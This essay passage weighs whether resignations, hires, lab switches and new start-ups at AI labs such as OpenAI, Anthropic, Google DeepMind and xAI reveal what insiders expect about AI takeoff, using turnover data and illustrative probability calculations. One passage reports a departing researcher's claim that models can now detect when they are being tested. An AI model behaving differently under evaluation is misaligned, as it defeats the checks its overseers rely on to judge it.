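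Alchian still had good reason to pick lithium. He was choosing from a short list of companies and could compare each with the others, so news that lifted metal producers in general would not have misled him. The Lithium Corporation was also small and specialised enough for one new use of lithium to affect its share price. Newhard leaves DuPont and Westinghouse out of his test because radioactive metals were too small a part of their business. Someone asking whether takeoff is near has no such list of companies to compare, and an AI lab's valuation can rise because of chatbots, coding tools or enthusiasm for AI in general.

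Neither man learned when a bomb would work. Flyorov had the same evidence about Germany as about the United States, but Germany never built one. The lack of publications showed that people were trying to build a bomb, which is easier to establish than how close they were. It would show less at an AI lab, because commercial rivalry alone is enough reason to stop publishing.

People also still tell these stories because Flyorov and Alchian were right. An analyst who wrongly picked beryllium that winter would have had no reason to mention it in interviews forty years later, so these two successes can't show how often this kind of inference works.

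### What carries over to takeoff

Economists' tests apply most closely to questions such as whether one lab will have a worse quarter than its rivals. An unusually large number of researchers and engineers leaving that lab would be some evidence that it will. Takeoff is different because it has no precedent and may happen years after employees have made their choices.

The tests also relied on averages. The hypothetical investor in Agrawal and colleagues' study held shares in up to about 250 companies on each side and changed them every month for decades, so the effects of illnesses, family moves and quarrels with managers mostly cancelled out. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so one quarrel among founders can account for most of a year's prominent departures.

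Traders in Google's markets also got regular practice, because the markets paid out every quarter. The optimistic bias in prices faded over about two years as experienced traders bet against it and unsuccessful ones dropped out. Lab employees get similar practice at predicting benchmark scores and release dates, but nobody has a series of past takeoffs to learn from.

This kind of optimism would make an insider's belief less informative even if outsiders knew exactly what it was. If, as before, an insider has a 0.6 chance of expecting takeoff when it is near and a 0.3 chance when it isn't, learning that the insider expects it raises an observer's probability that takeoff is near from 20% to about 33%. If working on the project raises those chances to 0.8 and 0.6, the observer's probability rises only to 25%. These numbers are invented, and the bias could also run the other way, because Google's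 employees leaned towards outcomes they wanted and some lab employees badly want takeoff not to happen.

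## What it means when people leave a lab

The best-known attempt to use resignations to judge how close AGI is dates from August 2024. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, left that month for a rival lab, Anthropic. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went on leave until the end of the year, and reporters learned that Peter Deng, a vice-president of product, had also left.

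Tangermann's *Why Are OpenAI's Most Prominent Employees Leaving?* collects the reactions, including de Kraker's question and Marcus's "inconceivable". Marcus thought the exits ruled out "major profitability" in the near future as well as AGI, and predicted that people would remember August 2024 as "the month in which the Generative AI bubble burst".

Only one of the three was clearly a new resignation. An OpenAI spokesperson said Deng had left "in recent months", according to SCMP, the Hong Kong newspaper. Brockman came back, and *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that he was speaking in public as OpenAI's president in November 2026.

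### Would anyone leave just before AGI?

Employees who leave a lab generally keep their vested shares. De Kraker and Marcus assume that people who left OpenAI would miss out on whatever was coming, but financially that is often wrong. Coxon, for example, still had his OpenAI shares when he resigned from Anthropic, according to Axios. Schulman had been at OpenAI for almost nine years, so many of his shares had probably vested too. If AGI made OpenAI enormously valuable after he left, he would still profit.

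People who leave a lab may also stay in the field. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* points out that Schulman and other prominent people who left OpenAI kept working on AI, which suggests that they doubted the company rather than the technology. Schulman, for example, joined a company that was trying to build much the same thing.

Schulman had also talked about AGI arriving soon. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a podcast interview from May 2024, Patel asked him what OpenAI would do if AGI came within a year. Schulman didn't expect it that quickly, but said it "could be two or three years instead". His median estimate for when AI would replace his own job was "maybe five years". Three months later he left for Anthropic. Someone who had privately given up on AGI would have had little reason to choose Anthropic in particular, which weakens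 a reply Marcus could make, that the resignation shows what Schulman really thought better than the podcast does.

Brockman may just have been tired. He wrote that it was his "first time to relax since co-founding OpenAI nine years ago", and added that "we still have a safe AGI to build". Someone who expects AGI in two or three years can take the autumn off and return before it arrives.

### What happened to Marcus's forecast

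Marcus also predicted that valuations would fall, so later events can test his argument. In *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent*, he wrote that the collapse would probably come before the end of 2024.

More senior people left OpenAI in September 2024, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice-president of research (Fortune, 2024). Investors were then valuing the company at $150 billion, which Marcus, in *OpenAI's slow-motion train wreck*, called "absolutely insane". Its valuation reached $300 billion in March 2025, and by that August a planned share sale could have raised it to $500 billion, according to Fortune (2025). In November 2026 OpenAI reportedly raised money at $1.25 trillion, more than eight times the 2024 valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

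Marcus did better on profits. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026), but its operating loss was $10.9 billion (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元*, 2026). In 2024 he had been alarmed by a loss of $5 billion in a whole year. The company "remains far off from profitability", according to the *Wall Street Journal* (quoted in Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). Growth may be slowing too. At the end of November, annualised revenue had not risen for two months, and OpenAI was nearly 20% below its own projections for the quarter (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

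Marcus was right that major profitability wasn't close in August 2024. The departures added little evidence for this, because he already knew about the losses, which were much better evidence than three people's career decisions.

A lab's valuation can rise even if departures have harmed it. The essayist Gwern describes two possible worlds that would look much the same from outside for some time. Either OpenAI can spare the researchers it has lost and stays ahead, or it has already suffered fatal damage that outsiders will notice only when later models disappoint. The actual outcome was somewhere in between. Anthropic overtook OpenAI, with revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, although it counts sales through cloud partners more generously. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra and developed an even stronger model.

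Whether AGI was close in 2024 is harder to settle. Schulman's timeframe of two to three years runs until May 2027. AI has since solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, but in Hong's test none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Opinions of Marcus have also risen and fallen with the news. In August 2025, after OpenAI's troubled launch of GPT-5, Lichtenberg (2025) wrote in *'It's almost tragic'* that the backlash against AI was validating what Marcus had been saying for years.

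### The same argument in August 2026

The argument came back two years later in a newsletter called *The Lab Vibepocalypse*, which described many departures from the frontier labs "right as things get interesting". Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's former chief operating officer, had just announced his exit after eight years, and Noam Shazeer, Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat had left Google. *The Lab Vibepocalypse* predicted that these people would do well in their new ventures, but said that because they knew the technology and their former employers' progress so well, their decisions "suggest a degree of skepticism".

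It isn't clear what Dean and Ghemawat were sceptical about, but they may doubt that Google will build RSI first, as the newsletter's author suggests. They can hardly doubt that RSI is possible, because according to the newsletter they started their new company to build it.

Believing that RSI is near could even make it easier to leave. If AI can do most of the research, a new company needs fewer people to compete with an established one. Tony Wu, a co-founder of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, seems to have had something like this in mind when he left in February 2026. "A small team armed with AIs can move mountains", he wrote, according to Business Chief's *Elon Musk's xAI*.

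If takeoff is coming, people who move between AI companies can take part in it at either one, so much of its importance to their choice cancels out. The choice then depends on what differs between the two employers, such as computing power, colleagues, pay and the chance of being first. The main weakness in De Kraker's question is that he compares staying at OpenAI with missing AGI altogether, while Schulman was comparing OpenAI with Anthropic.

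The newsletter's list of names is also weaker evidence than it looks. Zoph is on it because he returned to OpenAI and then left again, so he has been part of two waves of departures. Another name came from a pseudonymous account on X, and the author couldn't identify the person. The list also includes Demis Hassabis, who gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind but stayed on as chairman. The author admits that "happy people leave great companies" and that it is hard to judge the state of a company from outside.

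Google's case also has an ordinary explanation. The newsletter mentions speculation that Google was moving away from research, and accounts from DeepMind's staff partly support this. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". DeepMind had also introduced a six-month embargo on some of its papers. These changes gave scientists who wanted to do open-ended research and publish it good reason to leave, regardless of when they expected takeoff.

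### Leaving as a warning

Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reports Kokotajlo's suspicion that the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 shared his alarm about AGI. Those who explained their resignations mostly talked about trust. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, from the same team, said he didn't want to end up working for "the Titanic of AI". In a letter about a proposed AI law in California, Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that they had resigned because they "lost trust" in OpenAI to develop its systems safely, honestly and responsibly. The letter gives some support to Kokotajlo's reading, because losing trust in an employer matters more if AGI is close, but a safety researcher who expected AGI in 2040 could have written the same letter.

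The date of a resignation is also weak evidence of when the person began to worry. Kokotajlo started thinking about leaving before OpenAI's board briefly fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. He quit in April 2024, at least five months later, and told Goldman he should have gone sooner. Insiders are only a few months ahead of outsiders, so if other worried employees take as long to act as Kokotajlo did, outsiders may already have seen much of what worried them by the time they resign.

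Kokotajlo thinks staying is also an unreliable guide to what people believe. He told Goldman that a company's majority opinion and its employees' incentives shape what they consider reasonable. On his account, it is unsurprising if a lab's employees conclude that their own lab should win the race. Some of those who stay may therefore hold their views partly because they stayed.

### What a costly exit proves

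Coxon gave up more than most when he left, forfeiting all his Anthropic shares. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he was also leaving the industry. A better offer or a better-placed rival might explain Schulman's departure, but not Coxon's. Coxon also accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, so it seems unlikely that he was making AI sound all-powerful to raise the value of his OpenAI shares.

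All this supports his sincerity, but not any particular date for takeoff. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* reports him as saying that concern about RSI motivated his decision and that the labs would "soon" have superhuman systems. He also wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Someone could write that whether they expect takeoff in 2027, expect it in 2029, or give it a one in ten chance of happening at all.

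Some of Coxon's worries didn't depend on takeoff. He told Axios that models can now detect when people are testing them, and that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would.

Sincere people can also be wrong about dates. Newport recalls in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that an engineer who had left OpenAI was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Fortune (2026) counts at least four times since 2023 that more senior people gave some version of Coxon's warning. Anyone who took each of these warnings to mean that takeoff was a few months away would have been wrong several times by now.

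Coxon's most useful evidence may be what he reported about his colleagues. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. His resignation alone couldn't confirm this, but Hubinger and Marks made his account more credible by publicly confirming, in replies that Nolan reported, that people at Anthropic share the fear. Both stayed, so an outsider can't tell from resignations how many people there are afraid.

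Jimmy Ba, another co-founder of xAI, was unusual in giving a date for his prediction. In his farewell post in February 2026, he wrote that recursive self-improvement (RSI) loops would "likely go live" within twelve months, according to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026). He also wrote that he wanted "to recalibrate my gradient on the big picture", a machine learning joke about changing direction. Ba therefore left while publicly expecting RSI within a year, the combination De Kraker found so hard to believe.

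Ba may have left for different reasons. Reuters' *Two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI resign, joining exodus* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that his resignation followed tensions in xAI's technical team over demands for better models. Musk was also reorganising the company, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that this had "required parting ways with some people". Ba described his exit as a resignation, but outsiders can't always tell whether someone chose to leave or was forced out.

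The prediction would deserve just as much weight if Ba had made it and stayed. It may even deserve less as part of a farewell, since co-founders usually own a good deal of their company and lose nothing by leaving an optimistic message. It can be checked in February 2027, but whether it has come true will depend on what counts as a loop. Some people would say that the doubled pace METR estimated at Anthropic already counts, while Davidson's intelligence explosion would be a much harder test.

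### How many people leave anyway

These exits are informative only to the extent that they differ from normal turnover. The most recent direct comparison of labs is SignalFire's, published in May 2025. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, it gives the share of employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later. The last column of the table converts this share into a yearly rate, assuming people were equally likely to leave in each year.

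| Company | Still there after two years | Implied loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | about 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | about 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

For comparison, SignalFire (2026) puts attrition at twelve large technology companies at about 9% among engineers and about 13% among sales and design staff. These figures include long-serving staff, who are usually less likely to leave than recent hires. Anthropic and DeepMind therefore look fairly normal, while OpenAI loses people considerably faster.

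Zeki's figures allow a check on more recent years. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, a net gain of 21. If it grew by 152% that year, its average rate since 2022, it lost about 7% of its starting headcount of researchers and engineers (152 divided by 21). The same calculation for OpenAI, with 5.7 hires per leaver and growth of 97%, gives about 21%. Growth in 2025 may have been well above or below the average, so these estimates are rough. But they put the two labs in the same order as SignalFire does, with OpenAI losing people two or three times as fast.

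OpenAI and Anthropic have models of broadly similar ability, and their researchers can see much the same trends. So a general expectation of takeoff would not easily explain why OpenAI loses so many more people than Anthropic. Differences in management, mission and the prospects for each company's shares are simpler explanations, though Anthropic's staff may expect takeoff more strongly and stay because of it.

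At these rates, many people leave without anybody writing about it. Even if all ten companies that Zeki tracks kept people as well as Anthropic does in SignalFire's figures, about 2,300 of their 20,900 researchers and engineers would leave each year, or 44 a week. A newsletter could list eight or nine departures every working day without anything unusual happening, although very senior people are a much smaller group.

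Some exits that sounded dramatic turn out to be about what normal turnover would produce:

- After Schulman left, OpenAI had three of its 11 founders, according to a TechCrunch count in Fortune (2024). (SCMP counted two.) The company was then almost nine years old. At a loss of 18% a year, about two of the 11 would remain.
- DeepMind has lost 13 of the 29 authors of its paper on AlphaFold2, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, by Zeki's count. Nolan describes these as heavy losses. But the paper came out in 2021, and at 12% a year about 14 of the 29 would have left by now.

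Founders and star researchers have more at stake than recent hires and receive more offers, so applying the turnover rate of recent hires to them is crude. Still, the comparison shows how quickly normal turnover adds up over several years.

If staff had left at a rate of 18% a year, OpenAI would have lost about four of its 30 AGI safety staff in the first eight months of 2024. By Kokotajlo's count, it lost 14. If people decided independently, the chance of losing that many at that rate would be less than one in 100,000. They clearly didn't decide independently, since both leaders of the main safety team resigned in May and OpenAI then dissolved it. The departures are strong evidence that something had gone wrong for safety researchers at OpenAI, but they don't show how close those researchers thought AGI was.

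The other case is xAI, which lost five of its remaining 11 founders in about a year. At OpenAI's rate, two departures would be normal, and the chance of five or more would be about one in thirty. That is unusual for one company, but there are several labs and many well-known teams, so journalists will find a similar group of departures fairly often.

### Why one departure supports opposite conclusions

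Schulman's exit appears in both arguments. Marcus took it as evidence that AGI wasn't close. Goldman's list of departing safety staff also includes Schulman, and Kokotajlo suspected that people on the list shared his own belief that OpenAI was close to AGI and unprepared for it.

Schulman's account gives little support to either Marcus or Kokotajlo. He had already said that AGI might be two or three years away, which counts against Marcus. When he left he wrote, "I'm not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI", according to Silicon Republic. He called the move a personal decision about where to focus his efforts, and said he wanted to do more technical work. People are often polite about an employer they have just left, so this may not be the whole story, but it is direct evidence of his motives, which Marcus and Kokotajlo had to guess.

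Their guesses came from different ideas of what lab employees want. Marcus's argument makes sense if insiders mainly want a share of the money and glory, because they would then stay for AGI. If they mainly want AGI to go safely, they might well leave a company they thought was close to AGI and careless, so Kokotajlo's argument makes sense.

Two observers can agree about how each kind of employee behaves and still draw opposite conclusions from the same departure if they disagree about how common each kind is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee who mainly wants rewards has a 5% chance of leaving in a given year if AGI is near and a 15% chance if it isn't, while for an employee who mainly cares about safety the chances are 30% and 10%. An observer who thinks 90% of the staff mainly want rewards will put the overall chance that an employee leaves at 7.5% if AGI is near and 14.5%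 if it isn't, and so will treat a departure as evidence that AGI isn't near. An observer who thinks only 30% of them do will put the chances at 22.5% and 11.5%, and will treat the same departure as evidence that AGI is near.

If both observers start out thinking there is a 20% chance that AGI is near, one departure lowers the first observer's estimate to about 11% and raises the second's to about 33%. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. If two-thirds of the staff were after rewards, the two effects would cancel and a departure wouldn't change an observer's estimate.

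Knowing who left helps somewhat. Deng worked on consumer products and Leike on controlling superhuman AI, so it would be odd to assume they had the same motives. In 2024 OpenAI's safety researchers left at several times the normal rate, and for them Kokotajlo's idea of what employees want is clearly more plausible than Marcus's. But Kokotajlo's conclusion also requires safety researchers to be more likely to leave when AGI is near. Some might be more likely to stay then, because they think a careless company would need them most. Others would leave a company that neglected safety however far off AGI was. If those two groups are large enough, even a mass resignation of safety researchers is no evidence that AGI is near.

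## What it means when people join, switch or found labs

People who leave an AI company often join another or start their own, and where they go can be informative even when their leaving isn't. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) reported that labs and investors were "increasingly organizing around the possibility" that AI's self-improvement loop is beginning to close. Its examples were Lilian Weng's move from Thinking Machines to OpenAI and two new companies, Recursive Superintelligence and Discovery Loop.

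News reports often group people who join labs from universities or other technology companies with those who switch labs or found new ones. But an expectation of takeoff would have different effects on decisions to join a lab, switch labs or found one.

| Decision | What the expectation reading predicts | What the competition reading predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Joining a lab from outside | People give up secure or independent jobs, even for less pay, to work on automating AI research | More people join as pay, share values and the number of vacancies rise |
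| Switching labs | People move to the lab they think will reach takeoff first or handle it best | People move for pay, computing power, freedom or colleagues |
| Founding a company | Few people do it if they think an established lab will soon be impossible to catch | More people do it when investors offer a lot of money |

### Why joining depends on takeoff more than switching does

For example, a professor might be choosing between her university and two labs. The values in the table are invented and cover everything she cares about, from pay to how interesting the work is.

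| Job | Value without takeoff | Value with takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| University | 15 | 15 |
| Lab A | 12 | 32 |
| Lab B | 14 | 34 |

If she puts the probability of takeoff at p, lab A is worth 12 + 20p to her. This is more than the university's 15 only if p is above 15%, so an observer who knew these values and saw her join lab A would learn that she gives takeoff a better than 15% chance. Lab B is worth 2 more to her than lab A with or without takeoff, so she would prefer it whatever her value of p. If she then moves from lab A to lab B, the observer learns which lab she prefers but nothing new about p.

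A switch is evidence about takeoff only if the new lab's advantage depends on takeoff. Suppose lab B paid badly but looked likely to reach RSI first, so that it was worth 11 without takeoff and 38 with it. A researcher at lab A would move only if p was above about 14%. In practice, the lab that seems to be ahead usually also has plenty of computing power and shares rising in value, so researchers have good reason to move there whatever they expect.

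Joining becomes less informative as labs pay more. If lab A raised its pay until the job was worth 16 without takeoff, the professor would accept even if she thought takeoff was impossible.

### Joining a lab from outside

Andrej Karpathy's move to Anthropic in May 2026 looks like a good case for the view that staff moves reveal what insiders expect. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, later led Tesla's computer vision team, and by 2026 was working independently, with a large audience for his lessons on AI. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), he joined to help start a team that uses Anthropic's model, Claude, to speed up research on pre-training, the very large training runs that give a model its core knowledge. He wrote that the next few years at the frontier would be "especially formative" and that he was excited to get back to research.

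He had been much more cautious seven months earlier, in October 2025, when he argued on Patel's podcast that AGI was still a decade away, as Mowshowitz recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. Roytburg (2025) put his line "The models are not there" in the headline of *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* In a later podcast, which Web Directions' *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI* summarises, he said he worked outside the frontier labs because of his independence and the influence he could have elsewhere in the field, but he then changed his mind.

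Much of what might have changed it was public. Karpathy said he had been in a "state of AI psychosis" since December, testing the latest models as hard as he could. By March he had released autoresearch, a tool that has an AI agent run machine learning experiments without supervision. Fortune (2026) reports that Tobias Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, left it working on an AI model overnight. It ran 37 experiments and improved the model's performance by 19%.

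People aren't yet insiders when they decide to join a lab. Anthropic may have told Karpathy something in confidence while recruiting him, but he had already seen enough with public tools to explain his interest in automated research. His move is fairly good evidence that he thought this work had become important, but much weaker evidence of what Anthropic's staff knew. It is also consistent with his earlier forecast, because someone who expects AGI in ten years could still find the next few years formative.

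Academics and technology executives joined Anthropic at around the same time. iFeng's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) lists Jelani Nelson, who headed computer science at Berkeley, the economists Chad Jones and Anton Korinek, and Eric Boyd, who ran Microsoft's AI platform. It also lists eight former chief technology officers of start-ups worth over $1 billion, seven of whom gave up management to join as ordinary technical staff. The article concludes that the only reasonable explanation is that these eight have seen a capability curve the public can't see yet. It says the public usually finds out 12 to 24 months later.

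The hidden curve can explain why they joined only if they saw it before Anthropic had much reason to show it to them. More than a thousand start-ups are also worth over $1 billion, so eight former technology chiefs joining in about a year and a half isn't many. Jones joined while on leave from Stanford, so he can easily go back, and as an economist who studies AI and growth, he has an obvious professional reason to spend time at a lab.

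Pay is a simpler explanation for many of the other moves. According to iFeng, even a junior software engineer at Anthropic typically gets $250,000 in salary and $125,000 in options. Axios reported that Amodei worries about recruits who come for the money. If he is right, some people join Anthropic because its shares are valuable, and more would join after a successful funding round even if nobody's view of takeoff had changed.

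Asking recruits about their motives may not settle the question, because a lab that wants people who share its outlook gives applicants a reason to say they do. iFeng repeats a social media user's story about an applicant who deleted all their posts supporting open-source software, rehearsed the argument that open source is a security risk, and got a job at Anthropic paying $1 million. The story is hearsay, but other applicants have the same incentive.

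### Switching between labs

Noam Shazeer and John Jumper left Google in the same week of June 2026, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*. Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on AlphaFold, went to Anthropic.

If both men expected takeoff, they disagreed about the best place to be when it came. They clearly agreed only that they would rather not be at Google, and Google's own difficulties may be enough to explain that. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported in August that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late and that some people at the company partly blamed low morale.

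Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, joined Anthropic soon after he did, according to iFeng. They may have reached the same view of Anthropic independently, or they may have wanted to keep working with Jumper. Because colleagues influence each other, the three moves together are not much stronger evidence than one.

The ordinary reasons for switching are clearest at Thinking Machines, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. Two of its co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI in January 2026 with Sam Schoenholz, another early member of the team. (Thinking Machines had fired Zoph, and the two companies disagreed about the reason. According to OpenAI, he had already told Murati that he was considering leaving.) Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, suggest several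 causes besides the money that a former OpenAI researcher emphasised:

- Shares in a young company are riskier than shares in Google or Meta, which staff can sell, or in a lab that is close to a stock market listing.
- Nvidia gives priority to the biggest buyers of AI chips, so a new lab may struggle to get enough computing power for its research.
- Thinking Machines had released only one product, and some staff were frustrated that its plans were unclear, although the former OpenAI researcher said the company had since dealt with this.

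At OpenAI, the three were to report, directly or through Zoph, to the executive in charge of applications rather than the head of research. Kahn and Goldman think this may mean the three wanted to build products. People who returned because they thought RSI was close would more likely have wanted to work on research.

Weng's move in July fits better with the view that staff moves reflect expectations about takeoff, because her new job involved recursive self-improvement (RSI). She had said she was leaving Thinking Machines because of her health, and *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than ever before. A day after she left, OpenAI confirmed that she was coming back. She would lead a senior team supporting research across the company, including RSI, according to Huxiu's *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking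 Machines Lab离职* (2026).

These explanations are compatible. Huxiu points out that Weng wanted to stop being a co-founder, with open-ended responsibility for a whole company, and never said she wanted to stop doing research. She was also interested in RSI before the move. iFeng's *裸辞48小时后，北大才女翁荔入职OpenAI* (2026) describes a long blog post she published about it on 4 July. She argued that improving the "harness", the software around a model that handles planning, workflow and storage, is a more practical way to start self-improvement than having models rewrite their own weights, the numbers that training sets.

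This post is much better evidence of what Weng expects than her change of employer is. She was already working on self-improvement at Thinking Machines, so the move mainly suggests that OpenAI was a better place for her to do that work, perhaps because the job was narrower.

Her new job also reveals little about OpenAI's private expectations. iFeng reports that the company had already published a timetable for an AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated research system by March 2028. When OpenAI published two pieces in September that discussed RSI, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote of the term, "I think it's their new AGI". If he is right, RSI will appear in more job titles partly because the term has become fashionable.

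By the end of July, four of Thinking Machines' six co-founders had left, three of them for OpenAI. Thirteen of the 42 founding staff had also left, according to Huxiu. At OpenAI's usual attrition rate, about ten would have left since Thinking Machines launched in February 2025, so only the co-founders' departures are striking. They suggest that people who had worked at both companies preferred OpenAI.

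### How hiring concentrates without takeoff

AI staff were already gathering at the field's main employers long before the current labs were famous, so a cluster of well-known researchers at one or two labs doesn't necessarily mean they know something. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced this earlier pattern in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, using a database of about 535 million employment records. They searched job titles and descriptions for AI-related terms, then counted the people who moved between listed companies each year from 2010 to 2022, separately for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia.

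The researchers wanted to know how strongly past hiring predicts future hiring, a pattern network scientists call preferential attachment. Their model assumes that a company with k past hires attracts new ones at a rate proportional to k^α. When α is 1, a company with ten times as many past hires gets ten times as many new ones. When α is above 1, it gets more than ten times as many, and the leaders tend to pull further ahead.

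| Market | α for people leaving AI jobs | α for people leaving other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.046 | 0.965 |
| Europe | 1.035 | 0.960 |
| Southeast Asia | 1.239 | 0.972 |

These figures imply that an American company with ten times as many past hires as a competitor will make about 11.1 times as many new AI hires, but only 9.2 times as many other new hires. This modest difference adds up over many years. The top tenth of companies made 56% of AI hires in 2010 and 73% in 2022. Even in 2022, AI hiring was less concentrated than other hiring, where the top tenth's share was about 83% throughout.

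This pattern could arise even if nobody believed in takeoff. Suppose one company has hired 1,000 AI researchers and another has hired 100, and researchers usually hear about jobs from former colleagues. The larger company has ten times as many people to recommend it, which by itself would give it ten times as many new hires and an α of 1. If it can also offer more computing power, so that each recommendation is 11% more likely to succeed, it gets 11.1 times as many hires and α becomes about 1.046, the American figure. Li and colleagues add that some companies may be consistently more attractive employers, so they would hire more people in both the past and the future without the earlier hires causing the later ones.

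Expectations of takeoff are also an unlikely explanation given the years studied. OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022, and the American companies most central to these moves included Walmart, General Motors and JPMorgan Chase, where few people were probably preparing for RSI. The study leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private, so it can't show how strongly frontier labs attract people now. But it does show that some concentration is normal in AI hiring, so the concentration of researchers at Anthropic would have to be well above normal to suggest anything about takeoff.

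It is also normal for the leading employers to change. Li and colleagues ranked companies by how many AI staff they attracted, giving more weight to hires from companies that were themselves highly ranked. In the United States, about 73% of companies in the top tenth stayed there from one year to the next, compared with 91% when the ranking was based on other kinds of staff. Google losing ground to Anthropic and OpenAI would fit this pattern.

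A company's place in the ranking also helps predict its value. When a company moved up by one standard deviation, other things being equal, its enterprise value (roughly the value of its shares plus its net debt) was about 2.3% higher the next year. Li and colleagues suggest that better prospects may attract researchers and investors at the same time. But their calculation removes anything that affected all the companies equally in a given year, so the result only concerns how companies will do relative to each other. If a coming takeoff had improved every company's prospects equally, the calculation would have removed that too.

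### Founding a company

Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat left Google in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, two other senior Google researchers. *The Lab Vibepocalypse* described the company's purpose as building RSI. Discovery Loop's website doesn't use that term, but the founders write there that they will first automate machine learning research, then use the results to improve their own technology before moving on to other sciences. Dean (2026) wrote in *Our Seed Round* that "It's early, but we're starting to close the loop", and reported that by December the company had 43 staff and had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops.

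Dean explains the founders' exit by saying that a small company now has room to compete, whereas *The Lab Vibepocalypse* saw it as a sign of doubt about Google. The day after the announcement, he said at Stanford that everyone in a small company can concentrate on one goal, and that cloud computing lets a well-funded small team rent computing power that only giants like Google used to have (Liu, 2026, *“只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业*).

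Both explanations could be true, and both imply that the founders don't think an established lab is about to become impossible to catch. In one, the opportunity comes from Google's weakness, and in the other it comes from cheaper entry for everybody. Murati and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Thinking Machines when OpenAI was widely seen as the leader. This suggests that Google's weakness isn't the full explanation, because if it were, people would found companies mainly after leaving labs that had fallen behind.

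Lack of money is a reason to doubt that a small company can compete. Discovery Loop has raised $1.2 billion, a large sum for 43 people. But Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on data centres and other long-term investments in 2026, according to Li and colleagues. At that rate, $1.2 billion would cover about two and a half days. Dean says his team is at least ten times as productive per person as what they have seen elsewhere, which would make 43 people equivalent to at least 430. But if experiments are the bottleneck, as in the weak version of Davidson's loop, extra productivity can't fully replace chips.

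The founders may therefore think that better ideas matter more than computing power, or that they have time to raise much more money. Some of their remarks suggest they think they have time. In his December post, Dean calls the project a "lengthy" journey, and at Stanford he described AI as midway through its development (Huxiu's *Jeff Dean离开Google后首亮相*, 2026). Le has said that current models aren't very good at coming up with original research ideas, so people will still help to supply them at first. This suggests he doesn't expect the loop to run by itself within months.

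The founders also took less of a risk than it might seem. Dean had been at Google for 27 years, so he has presumably already earned a lot from its shares. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reportedly held several meetings to persuade the four to stay, and when they refused, the company invested in Discovery Loop and agreed to supply its cloud computing. OpenAI has rehired people from Thinking Machines, which suggests that the founders would have jobs to go to if their start-up failed. Dean also told the *New York Times* that the new company might make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. That is harder at a listed company, and it is a reason to leave regardless of what he thinks about takeoff.

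Other founders have raised money for similar plans, but their companies are even weaker evidence of what people at frontier labs know. Richard Socher was running You.com, an AI search company, when he announced a start-up for self-improving AI in January 2026 (Axios, *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, 2026). His company, Recursive Superintelligence, has since raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*. Two former Google researchers founded Ricursive Intelligence, which has raised $335 million to build AI that designs better chips, which would then train better AI (The Star, *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI*, 2026). This cycle depends on manufacturing, and a new chip usually takes years to design and produce, so the founders could believe in self-improvement without expecting it to happen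 suddenly.

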